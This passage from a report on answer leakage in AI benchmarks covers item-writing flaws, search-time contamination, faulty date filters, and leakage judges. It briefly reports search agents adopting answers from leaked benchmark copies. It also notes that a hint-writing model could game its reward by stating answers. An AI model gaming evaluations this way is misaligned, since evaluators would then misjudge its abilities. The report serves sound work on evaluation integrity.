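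| Options contain absolute terms | Only if they are in wrong options | 6.6 | 11.7 |

Exams and other benchmarks differ widely in their rates of some faults, such as logical cues, but only slightly in their rates of convergence. Much of the convergence in the other benchmarks comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where BenchMarker flagged convergence in 76% of the items. The exam percentages may be too high, because the judge raised many false alarms on university exams.

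Clarity problems are even more common in items from outside student exams. BenchMarker flagged 61.1% of those items for not stating the full problem in the question and 53.6% for unclear language. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, at least 90% of items broke two or more of the 19 rules, but an item can break several rules without containing any cue to the answer.

This mixture makes the effect on scores hard to interpret. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Cues should make items easier, so unclear wording probably outweighs their effect, although the flawed items may also differ from the rest in other ways. Balepur and colleagues also compared items with and without *shortcuts*, cues that let models pick the right option without seeing the question, and the models averaged 77% on both. They don't break the scores down by writing rule, so their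 results don't measure how much any one cue helps.

Removing items that broke two or more rules also changed the model ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. But the top two scores on the remaining items were close, at 96.1% for Gemini and 95.8% for GPT-5. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less. Removing only the items with shortcuts left the order unchanged, which suggests that unclear wording affected the ranking more than shortcuts did, although far fewer items had shortcuts.

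### Repairs that add new faults

Cleaning a benchmark can reduce some faults but make others more common. GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible way to continue a description. According to BenchMarker, the cleaning reduced the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length from 52% to 43%. But the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%, possibly because an automatic filter chose which items to keep.

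MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and adds wrong options written by language models. The ten models scored 63% on it, compared with 79% on MMLU. BenchMarker found implausible wrong options in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, compared with 10%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the gold answer is "zero", but a language model added "does not change" as a wrong option.

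An implausible option can raise scores by making the answer easier to guess, while a second correct option can lower them because someone who knows the subject may choose it and lose marks. MMLU-Pro's lower scores therefore don't show that its options are free of cues.

Asking a model to rewrite the whole item also had mixed results. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model to rewrite TruthfulQA items, using a list of the errors BenchMarker had found. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had a new error. Some of these may be false alarms by the judge. Even so, a developer who repairs an item should check it again for every cue, not only the one that prompted the repair.

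### Questions that echo the context

A question can also reveal where in the context to look. Suppose a long report on the tomato trial contains the sentence "In week three, the leaves on the lowest branches were yellow." If the question is "What colour were the leaves on the lowest branches in week three?", a test-taker can search the report for the same words, find that sentence and copy the colour.

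This overlap is not a leak in an ordinary reading test, but it is if the item is meant to test whether someone can recognise relevant information in a long text. The question has six main words: colour, leaves, lowest, branches, week and three. The sentence with the answer contains five of them. Another sentence, "In week three, the researchers refilled the water tank", contains only two. A developer can count the matching words in every sentence of the context and look for items in which the sentence with the answer clearly has the most.

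*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap from a common type of test, in which researchers hide one relevant sentence in a long, unrelated text. One hidden sentence says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Searching for "Dresden" won't find the sentence, so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

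The models did well when the surrounding text was short, so most of them could make the connection. With 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, most scored less than half as high as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The task became much easier when Modarressi and colleagues restored the shared words, so a high score on a test with this overlap may mean only that a model is good at matching words.

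These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may handle long texts better. But the search programs that supply models with text still have this difficulty, as their poor results on the QUIT passages show.

Removing shared words can also change what an item tests. "Did the plants show any sign of poor nutrition?" shares no main words with the sentence about yellow leaves, but the test-taker has to know that yellowing lower leaves can be a sign of poor nutrition. A model that gets this question wrong may have missed the sentence or failed to connect yellow leaves with poor nutrition. Asking the same question with only that sentence as context can distinguish these two failures. NoLiMa uses short texts for the same purpose.

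## Answers that arrive through web search during the test

A model that searches the web during a test adds text to its context that nobody can review in advance, so even a clean item can start to leak. For example, a model could probably find the paper behind SciPredict's capuchin item by searching for the question, and the paper's title states the gold answer.

A search may return a copy of the benchmark with its gold answers. It may also return another page that reproduces the question, such as an exam-preparation site, or the document the question came from. If the question asks for a prediction, the search may return a page written after the event. Researchers often call leaks from benchmark copies and reproduced questions *search-time contamination*, but they count as answer leakage in this report.

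### Copies of the benchmark

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three benchmarks. They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name. They flagged about 3.4% of the 2,500 expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), about 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. In some logs, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset and adopted that instead.

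To check whether the flagged questions were just easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks added about half a percentage point to an overall HLE score.

Checking web addresses misses an answer copied to someone's blog, and it would flag a Hugging Face page about athletes, because "athlete" contains "hle". Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. This lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that newer pages had helped, although not all of those pages necessarily contained leaked answers.

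Benchmark developers can't easily prevent copying. HLE and GPQA were behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies, and some of them had removed the *canary string*, a marker developers add so that others can recognise the data and exclude it from training.

### Three types of leakage in medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leakage beyond Hugging Face. A *deep research agent* is a model that runs many searches, opens pages and combines what it finds. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, which records every step, on six sets of medical and scientific questions, and distinguished three types of leakage.

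| Type | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results whose addresses suggest a benchmark or question bank | Matching the addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no gold answer | Dividing the longest run of text that the page shares with the question by the question's length |
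| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its gold answer | Asking a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also sees the gold answer |

Only explicit answer leakage necessarily reveals the answer. The patterns used to flag suspicious web addresses include common words such as "test" and "question", so a page about blood tests could match. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions where a suspicious address turned up. Finding the question without its answer didn't reliably help either. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, accuracy in those cases was only 62%, perhaps because the agent searches for a question's exact wording when it is stuck.

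The language model flags a page only if it contains long verbatim passages from the question and pairs them with the gold answer. This excludes legitimate evidence, such as medical guidelines from which a reader could work out the answer. But it also excludes pages that retell the same case in other words and name the diagnosis, so the counts below may be too low. Wang and colleagues report questions with explicit answer leakage in two groups, which the table combines.

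| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy with search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.9% | 92.0% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% | 15.4% |
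| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.6% | 28.5% |

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's overall HLE score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address turned up. The detector found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to the overall score. The rest of the gap may come from missed leaks or from differences in difficulty. On MedMCQA, leaving out the 507 leaking questions lowers the score from 87.3% to about 84.7%.

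To check the detector, the researchers labelled the first 160 Medbullets questions by hand and found a precision of 100% and a recall of 83.3%. The detector flagged only ten of the agent's steps in all of Medbullets, so it must have found either five of six leaks or ten of twelve. Missing one more would have lowered recall to 67% or 75%. On MedQA, people checked only the flagged cases, which gave a precision of 94.85% but no estimate of recall.

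A high leakage rate doesn't always inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can't have added much.

The leakage rate also depends on where an agent searches. Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions. But it had leaks on 65 or 78 of 100 PubMedQA questions (the paper gives both counts), because it can find in PubMed the conclusions that PubMedQA's developers held back.

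An agent that finds a leaked answer might have answered correctly without it. Anthropic rechecked a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and found 11 cases where the agent had come across a leak. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

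Testing can also add clues to the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses Anthropic's observation that some commercial sites turn search queries into permanent pages. If an agent includes its guesses in a query, they can then appear in a later agent's search results.

### Why date filters fail

Researchers who backtest a forecaster often let it search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before a cutoff. The filter relies on the date attached to a page, and the page's content may be newer. For example, Yahoo Finance keeps a stock's price history at one address and adds to the table every trading day, so a search engine may give that page an old date and still show yesterday's price.

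In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events that had already happened. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and retrieved about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff.

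Some of these pages had changed since they first appeared. A database of North Korean missile launches dated from 2017 but included launches through 2023. Another page had an unchanged article from 2016, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't reliably catch these changes. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

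Search results can also reveal an answer by what they omit. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no.

### A scale for how much a page reveals

El Lahib and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, score each page from 0 to 4. Their example is a question about whether countries X and Y will both ratify a treaty by 2024, with a cutoff in January 2021. The last two columns give the percentage of questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

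| Score | Meaning | Example of later information | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | "Copyright 2024" | | |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| 2 | Weak signal | X joined a related initiative in 2023 | 94.1 | 96.1 |
| 3 | Major signal, or part of the answer | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 | 71.0 | 81.2 |
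| 4 | Reveals the answer | The official registry shows that X ratified in 2023 and that Y is not eligible | 41.0 | 54.8 |

A page whose only clue is something it leaves out can score at most 3, even if a careful reader would be nearly certain of the answer. The percentages cover all the results the searches returned, so a forecaster that reads only the top few would see fewer leaks.

The researchers measured the effect on forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages that contained nothing from after the cutoff, and 0.108 with pages scored 3 or 4. Almost all of its apparent skill came from the leaks. The researchers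 had chosen questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average inflation across all questions would be smaller.

### Two systems that filter search results

Since dates are unreliable, some researchers have a language model read each search result and remove any that leak the answer. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give this model the question, the cutoff and the gold answer. It removes anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff, including uncertain cases. It checks the search snippets first, then any page the forecaster opens.

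On 61 questions, five models scored 25 to 37 points lower with the filter than with unrestricted search. For example, when asked for the highest price of Apple stock on January 23, 2026, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three runs without the filter. Its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40 when the filter was on.

Chai and colleagues labelled 150 outputs from each tool without looking at the filter's decisions:

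| Output | Leaks blocked | Safe outputs blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | 24 of 26 | 4 of 124 | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Full pages | 41 of 41 | 14 of 109 | 74.5% | 100% |

In one of the two misses, the question was which film would top the US box-office chart on March 19, 2026. The snippet listed *Hoppers*, the correct answer, first among the films for March 13–15. The search engine had dated the page to 2019, and the filter did not detect the later date in the page's address or the answer it had been given.

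The filter also blocked a *Variety* article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before the announcement. The article was legitimate evidence, but the filter treated it as a leak because it correctly listed *Bugonia* as a likely best picture nominee, which pointed to the gold answer. An article from the same day that left out *Bugonia* might have passed, so a filter that uses the gold answer can bias the remaining evidence against that answer.

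*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by hiding the question and the gold answer from its filter. The filter sees only the cutoff and the search result, and removes any result that mentions an event, a plan or a prediction for a date after the cutoff. This also removes a lot of legitimate evidence, such as schedules and other people's forecasts. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of results that had already passed a date restriction.

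Four models scored 12.7 to 16.4 points lower with the filter than with the date restriction alone. The filter removed useful evidence along with the leaks, so this drop doesn't measure how much leaks inflated the scores. The drop was larger with Agentic Time Machine, but Chai and colleagues compared it with a search that had no date restriction, so the difference doesn't show that its filter is better.

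### What the audit of OracleProto can establish

Ma and colleagues then checked for leaks the filter had missed. They randomly sampled 10,000 of the results it had kept, and a language model, GPT 6.1 Sol, flagged 137 (1.37%) as stating facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137. They also read 1,000 of the 9,863 unflagged results and found no leaks.

The human check shows that the flags were reliable, but it doesn't rule out leaks that GPT 6.1 Sol missed. If 0.3% of the unflagged results leaked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no leaks about 5% of the time. The 9,863 unflagged results would then include about 30 missed leaks, which would raise the total to 167 and the leakage rate to 1.67%. The audit's recall would be 137/167, or 82%. The true leakage rate is unlikely to be much higher than 1.67% if the reviewers overlooked nothing.

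The audit also doesn't measure the filter's recall, which would require counting the leaks among the results the filter removed and comparing them with the leaks it let through.

Even if few search results leak, a larger share of attempts can include a leak, because each attempt draws on several results. In the four-model comparison, the filter kept about seven results for each attempt at a question. If 1.37% of results leak and the leaks are spread evenly, about 9% of attempts include at least one. But many of these leaks may not matter, since the audit counted any later fact, whether or not it helped answer the question.

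It could also miss a result that did reveal the answer. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded resolution date was June 8, so the filter allowed anything dated up to June 7. That cutoff was too late, because it let through a June 7 race report that named all three drivers. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts.

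### Blocking too much or too little

Chai and colleagues argue that it is safer to block too many pages than too few. A leak lets the forecaster copy the answer. If a page is wrongly blocked, the forecaster usually needs only another search, because other pages contain similar information. This is plausible for a widely covered event like the Oscars, but less so when only one or two pages have the relevant evidence.

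Suppose a model can correctly forecast 50 of 100 questions with all the legitimate evidence, and 40 with none. For 30 of the questions, an unfiltered search also reveals the answer, and the model always copies it. A lenient filter stops the leaks in 24 of those questions and removes a tenth of the legitimate evidence. A strict filter stops every leak but removes half the evidence. If accuracy falls in proportion to the evidence removed, the scores are:

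| Filter | Questions that still leak | Accuracy on the other questions | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50% | 65% |
| Lenient | 6 | 49% | 52% |
| Strict | 0 | 45% | 45% |

The lenient filter gives a score 2 points too high, and the strict filter gives one 5 points too low, so with these numbers the lenient filter is more accurate even though it lets some leaks through. If the model could replace the blocked evidence by searching again, as Chai and colleagues expect, the strict filter would be more accurate.

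A search filter can be checked by comparing filtered scores with scores on forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, since web searches can't reveal those answers. Chai and colleagues compared the two sets of scores for 11 runs of five forecasting methods and found a correlation of 0.92, so the methods ranked in much the same order on both tests. But the correlation would be the same if the filter lowered every method's score by 5 points, so it can't show whether the filter blocks too much.

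## Human reviewers and language models as leakage judges

A *leakage judge* is a person or language model that reads an item, usually with the gold answer beside it, and decides whether the text reveals that answer. The models that filter search results and the experts who screened SciPredict's set-ups are both examples. Judges can recognise a paraphrase or combine several hints, which a text matcher can't do, but they disagree with one another and their mistakes are harder to predict than a matcher's.

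### What a judge sees and reports

A judge that has the gold answer can spot a leak in an item too hard for it to solve, but it also needs the question. If it sees only the answer "shorter" and the sentence "The researchers used the shorter pots," it can't know that the question is about plants and may wrongly flag the sentence as a leak. The judge should also see the whole context at once, or it will miss leaks spread across several remarks, like the three about fertiliser.

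The verdict can be a yes or no or a grade, with or without a reason. A reason helps the developer repair the item. If a judge flags the seedling item because it says each lamp hung a fixed distance above the leaves, the developer knows which sentence to cut.

To check a judge's precision and recall, people label a random sample of items, including some the judge marked as leak-free, without seeing its verdicts. They have to use the same definition of a leak as the judge.

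### A narrow prompt and a broad one

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write hints for hard mathematics problems, and rewarded it when a larger model reached the right answer after reading a hint. The small model could have earned the reward by solving the problem and putting the answer in a hint, so the researchers had a strong reason to look for leaks. With up to ten hints per problem and 128 attempts divided among them, the larger model solved 39.2% of 1,000 test problems at least once, compared with 19.0% without hints.

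Their judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, saw the gold answer and one hint, but not the problem. They told it to reply "yes" only if the hint stated the answer or something mathematically equivalent. A hint that gave only a method, strategy or partial set-up counted as "no". They also told the judge not to solve the problem. They avoided exact string matching because a short answer can appear in a hint by coincidence. The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint.

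Labiad and colleagues conclude that leakage can't explain the gain. If the judge missed few leaks, they are right about hints that state the answer, which could account for at most 3 of the 20 points. They don't report checking the judge against human reviewers, but the scores provide a separate limit. A model that reads the answer in a hint will nearly always repeat it, and only 2.18% of the attempts were correct, so no more than about 2% of the hints can have stated the answer. That is about 200 of the 10,000 hints, which could produce the whole gain if each one was for a different problem, so this limit alone doesn't rule out leakage as the explanation. But the judge would then have missed about four in five leaks, which seems unlikely for such a simple task. The judge's results don't cover hints that only imply the answer, because its prompt excludes them.

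Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowRL*, used a much broader prompt. They also wanted hints for training a model on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 solved each problem, extracted the general facts that the solution relied on, and then reviewed each fact next to the problem. It had to mark a fact as "strongly coupled" to the problem if the fact did any of the following:

- contained specific numbers from the problem or its solution, apart from common constants such as π;
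- mentioned objects, variables or arrangements unique to the problem;
- included an intermediate result or the final answer;
- referred to the problem indirectly, with a phrase such as "for this triangle".

This judge returned true or false with a brief reason, without receiving the gold answer. Yu and colleagues revised the failing facts by hand. They don't report how many facts failed or how often the judge was wrong.

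One published example suggests that the judge did not always apply the rules strictly. The problem asks how much paper Jackson can cover with a brush that paints "a narrow strip", and one of the facts is that a narrow strip of constant width can be treated as a rectangle. The phrase "narrow strip" seems to come from the problem. The fact reveals little of the answer, though, because the solver still has to convert the units and multiply.

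The table lists the verdicts under both prompts for sentences that a developer might add to the seedling item. The verdicts come from reading the rules literally, with "equivalent" in the narrow prompt extended from numbers to words. A real model might not follow the rules so closely.

| Added sentence | Does it leak? | Narrow prompt | Broad prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At four weeks the fan-blown group was the shorter of the two." | Yes | Flag | Flag |
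| "At four weeks the fan-blown group had put on less height." | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| "Every lamp hung 20 cm above the leaves, so by week four the lamps over the fan-blown group were the lower ones." | Yes, by implication | Pass | Flag |
| "Stems that bend repeatedly release ethylene, a hormone that slows the lengthening of cells." | Only if the item tests knowledge of hormones | Pass | Pass |
| "The researchers watered the fan-blown group in the mornings." | No | Pass | Flag |

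The broad prompt catches the sentence about the lamps but also flags the harmless one about watering, because both mention the fan-blown group. It would also flag most of the original context, since describing an experiment requires naming its groups and conditions. The broad prompt therefore suits background knowledge, which is supposed to be general. For a set-up, a developer could use the narrow prompt to find stated answers but would need another method to find implied ones.

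### Grading how much a context reveals

A yes-or-no verdict works poorly when an answer has many parts. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, the gold answer is a network showing which variables cause which others, with between 8 and 171 links. A list of variables can give away some of the links and not the rest. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.5, therefore graded each context on this scale:

| Score | Causal information in the context |
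|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 3 | Mild hints |
| 5 | Several links can be inferred |
| 8 | Most of the network can be inferred |
| 10 | The text alone is enough to recover most or all of the network |

The auditor also had to name the details behind each score. For example, it identified "unstable cargo loading" as an obvious cause of "stability loss", and a variable with "outcome" in its name as the probable end of a causal chain. The researchers had replaced the variables' original names with less recognisable ones, and the contexts with these new names all scored between 4 and 7.

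The published scores show signs of noise. The auditor graded a short version of each context, which had only the names of the variables, and a long version that added descriptions and possible values. The long version includes everything in the short one, so it can't reveal less. Yet it scored lower for 3 of the 25 networks in the published table, and for two of those the score fell from 6 to 4. An error of two points is large when all the scores lie within three points of each other. Developers can test any judge that gives graded scores this way, without human labels, by adding text to a context and checking that the score doesn't fall.

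The researchers call the scores an informed assessment, not an objective measurement. The scores had almost no relationship to how much accuracy improved when the researchers combined the language models' networks with statistical ones. Leaks should affect the language models' own accuracy more directly, but that also hardly varied with the scores. The average F1 score was 0.57 for networks whose short version scored 4 and 0.59 for those that scored 6 or 7. Either the leaks helped little or the leakage scores were too noisy to show the effect.

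### Finding where a chain of reasoning reveals the answer

When the context is a long piece of reasoning, the judge has to find where it gives away the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* cuts each piece of reasoning into ten parts of similar length and makes excerpts from them, the first with one part, the second with the first two, and so on up to the whole text. The leak point is the first excerpt that states the correct final answer.

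For competition mathematics, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the researchers used a program to find the leak point by searching for the correct answer as a standalone number. This can place the leak point too early. For example, if the answer is 12, a remark that there are 12 cases to check counts as a leak. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, they used a language model to help find the leak point.

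False alarms are a bigger problem here than with a single verdict, because one false alarm is enough to move the leak point. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of excerpts that don't contain the answer, and the answer appears only in the tenth. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first nine excerpts is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Requiring two flags in a row would prevent most of these errors.

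The paper's manual check covers a different set of labels. A language model labelled 494 excerpts that enabled a second model to solve a mathematics problem before the answer appeared. It classified the help in each excerpt as a general approach, a concrete intermediate result, or mixed or unclear. The researchers read a random sample of 50 excerpts and agreed with 42 of the labels (84%). They treat the labels as rough descriptions. With a sample of 50, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%, and the rate for the leak points may be quite different.

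The second model's behaviour gives some indirect support for the leak points in mathematics. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy closely tracked the rising share of excerpts that had reached the leak point. On the multiple-choice questions, 64.4% of first correct responses came before the leak point, but the leak-point labels could still be right, because a model can often answer such questions from its own knowledge.

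When the second model could continue reasoning before it answered, 88.11% of its first correct responses in mathematics came before the leak point. The leak point therefore marks where a reader can copy the answer, but a reader may be able to work it out much earlier. People and models taking a benchmark can usually reason as long as they like, so a judge that looks only for a stated answer may set the leak point too late.

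### Judges compared with people who used the hints

*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* compares two detectors of answer leakage in hints with reports from people who had just used the hints. The researchers had 18 open models write hints for 1,000 science questions and scored the hints automatically. They then chose the best-scoring model, Mistral-Small-24B, to write hints for a trial with people.

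The trial had 41 participants, mostly university students and recent graduates, after the researchers excluded five who had requested fewer than five hints. Each participant answered 30 questions without answer options. Ten questions had no hints, ten had hints written in advance, and ten had hints that the model adapted to the participant's wrong answers. Participants could request up to four hints and make up to five attempts at each question. They then saw the correct answer and reported whether each hint they had received had given it away.

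On average, participants got 6.36 of ten questions right without hints, 7.61 with the prepared hints and 7.88 with the adapted ones. They rated 1,149 hints and reported leaks in 15% of the prepared ones and 18% of the adapted ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the model planned the prepared hints as a set of four, but wrote each adapted hint without knowing how many more would follow.

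The researchers compared these reports with an exact text match and with a language-model judge, Gemma 3 27B. The judge was given the question, the gold answer and the hints, and output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the hints revealed "too much information about the answer".

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.834 | 0.075 |
| Language-model judge | 0.266 | 0.183 |

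Exact matching was usually right when it flagged a hint, but it missed over 90% of the leaks that participants reported. The language model found more of them but still missed over 80%, and nearly three-quarters of the hints it flagged were not leaks according to participants. If about 16% of hints leaked, then about 16% of randomly flagged hints would be leaks, so the model's precision was only somewhat better than chance.

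One question asks which atom the Bohr model works for, and the answer is hydrogen. Participants reported that one of its hints, "It is the first element on the periodic table," leaked the answer. Exact matching missed this leak because the hint doesn't contain the word "hydrogen".

The language model made a different kind of error on a question about the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust. It flagged a pair of hints as leaking the answer, but the participant did not. One of the hints mentioned the main component of bauxite, a common ore. That hint reveals the answer only to someone who knows that bauxite is the ore of aluminium.

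Both detectors would probably do better on some benchmarks than these figures suggest. The researchers had told Mistral not to reveal the answers, and had chosen it partly because its hints rarely contained them word for word, so there were few leaks that exact matching could find. A matcher would have much higher recall on the first drafts of OpenForesight, where the answer often appeared word for word. The language model judged all the hints for a question together, while participants rated each hint separately. The model and the participants were also answering different questions, since hints can reveal "too much" without giving the answer away. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what counts as a leak.

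### Estimating the number of leaks from the flags

If a detector's precision and recall are known, a developer can estimate how many leaks a dataset contains:

leaks ≈ flagged items × precision / recall

Multiplying the number of flags by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the leaks that the detector missed. With the exact-match figures from the chain-of-hints study, 100 flags imply 100 × 0.834 / 0.075, or about 1,100 leaks. With the figures for the language model, 100 flags imply about 145 leaks.

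The formula assumes that precision and recall were measured accurately, with correct labels and a large enough sample. If the reported leak rates describe individual hints, participants reported about 190 leaks, and exact matching found only about 14 of them. With numbers that small, the true recall could plausibly be from 4.5% to 12%, and the number of leaks estimated from 100 flags could be from about 700 to 1,900.

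It also assumes that the detector performs the same way on the new dataset, which is often false. Precision falls when leaks are rarer, and the recall of exact matching depends on how many of the leaks are word for word. For example, on the prepared hints that Mistral wrote for the study's automatic test of 1,000 questions, exact matching gave a leakage rate of 2.2% and the language model gave 38.2%. From these rates, the formula estimates true rates of 24% and 56%. These estimates can't both be right, even though the same model wrote the hints and the questions came from the same collection. One possible reason is that the automatic test always used four hints per question, while participants often stopped earlier.

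Checking a sample of the new dataset by hand is more reliable. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 items. Reviewers read all 100 and find 80 leaks, then read 100 of the other 900 at random and find 5. The estimated total is 80 + (5% of 900), or 125. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second sample, where reviewers found only 5 leaks, so the total could be between about 100 and 180. Reading more of the unflagged items would narrow that range.

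### Why judges make mistakes

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. A reviewer who knows that the answer is hydrogen may see "Think of a very light atom" as a leak, although someone who doesn't know might also consider helium or lithium. A model that has the gold answer can make a similar mistake, as the search filter did when it blocked a genuine prediction of the Oscar nominations.

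In the chain-of-hints trial, participants rated the hints after seeing the correct answer, so they may have reported too many leaks. But they had just tried the question and could remember whether a hint had helped. No group rated the hints before seeing the answer, so the size of any bias is unknown.

A reviewer who knows the answer can also miss a leak. A botanist reviewing the seedling item may see at once why the wind made the plants shorter and find that the context supports this explanation. She then has no reason to look for another way to reach the answer, so she may overlook the lamps.

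Experts and novices also notice different leaks, as with the bauxite hint. One participant saw no point in requesting hints for questions whose words they didn't understand. A reviewer should therefore know roughly as much as the intended test-taker. A benchmark that tests both language models and people may need two reviewers, because a model can probably define bauxite even if many of the people can't.

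Some disagreements come from the instructions. Two careful reviewers will give different verdicts on the lamps if one is looking for stated answers and the other for any shortcut. The definition should include borderline examples, such as the sentence about ethylene, and explain why each one does or doesn't count as leakage.

### What a second reviewer adds

When leaks are rare, two reviewers can agree on most items and still disagree about most of the leaks. Suppose two people review the same 200 items and each flags 20, with 10 in common. They agree on 180 items, or 90%, mainly because they both passed 170. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. They agree on only 10 of the 30 items that at least one of them flagged.

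The overlap also gives an estimate of how many leaks both reviewers missed, assuming that all their flags are correct and that they miss leaks independently. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 leaks, which suggests a recall of about 50%. The second reviewer found 20 leaks in total, so the benchmark should contain about 40. The two reviewers found 30 between them, which leaves about 10. The number missed is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the subtle leaks.

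The second reviewer can add more by working without the gold answer. They read the item as a test-taker would, answer the question, and write down which part of the text led to the answer. Multiple-choice items need this explanation because a guess among three options is right a third of the time. For example, a reviewer who writes "shorter, because the lamps were lower" has found a leak that the botanist may have missed, while one who writes "shorter, because bending slows growth" has used the intended reasoning.

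If the first reviewer flagged a hint as obvious but a second reviewer read it and still answered incorrectly, hindsight may have influenced the first reviewer's judgment. But the second reviewer may have known too little to use the hint, so one wrong answer isn't enough to rule out leakage.

A language model can also take this role, unless it already knows the answer. The auditor in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* recognised several famous networks despite the changed names and matched the new names to the originals. A human reviewer can judge each item only once without knowing the answer, so a developer who repairs a leak needs a different person to review the new version.

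## Tests that withhold or change part of the item

In a *partial-input test*, a model or a person tries to answer an item with part of it missing. If they still succeed, they didn't need the missing part. This measures leakage more directly than asking a leakage judge to read the item and predict whether its text would give a test-taker the answer. Researchers also change part of an item and see whether the answer changes. Neither kind of test depends on opinions about what looks obvious, but a single score can have several causes.

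### Five versions of an item

| Version | A high score suggests | A low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The test-taker can do without the context, because of prior knowledge, contamination or a wording cue | The test-taker needs the context, which may hold fair evidence or a leak |
| Context without the question | The context points to one answer by itself, or the test-taker guessed the question from it | The answer isn't plain from the context alone, though a leak may still work for someone who knows the question |
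| Options only | The options contain a cue, the model has memorised them, or it worked out the question from them | This test-taker found no usable pattern, though another might |
| Suspect sentence removed | The test-taker already knew the answer, or another sentence reveals it too | The sentence mattered, either as a leak or as necessary evidence |
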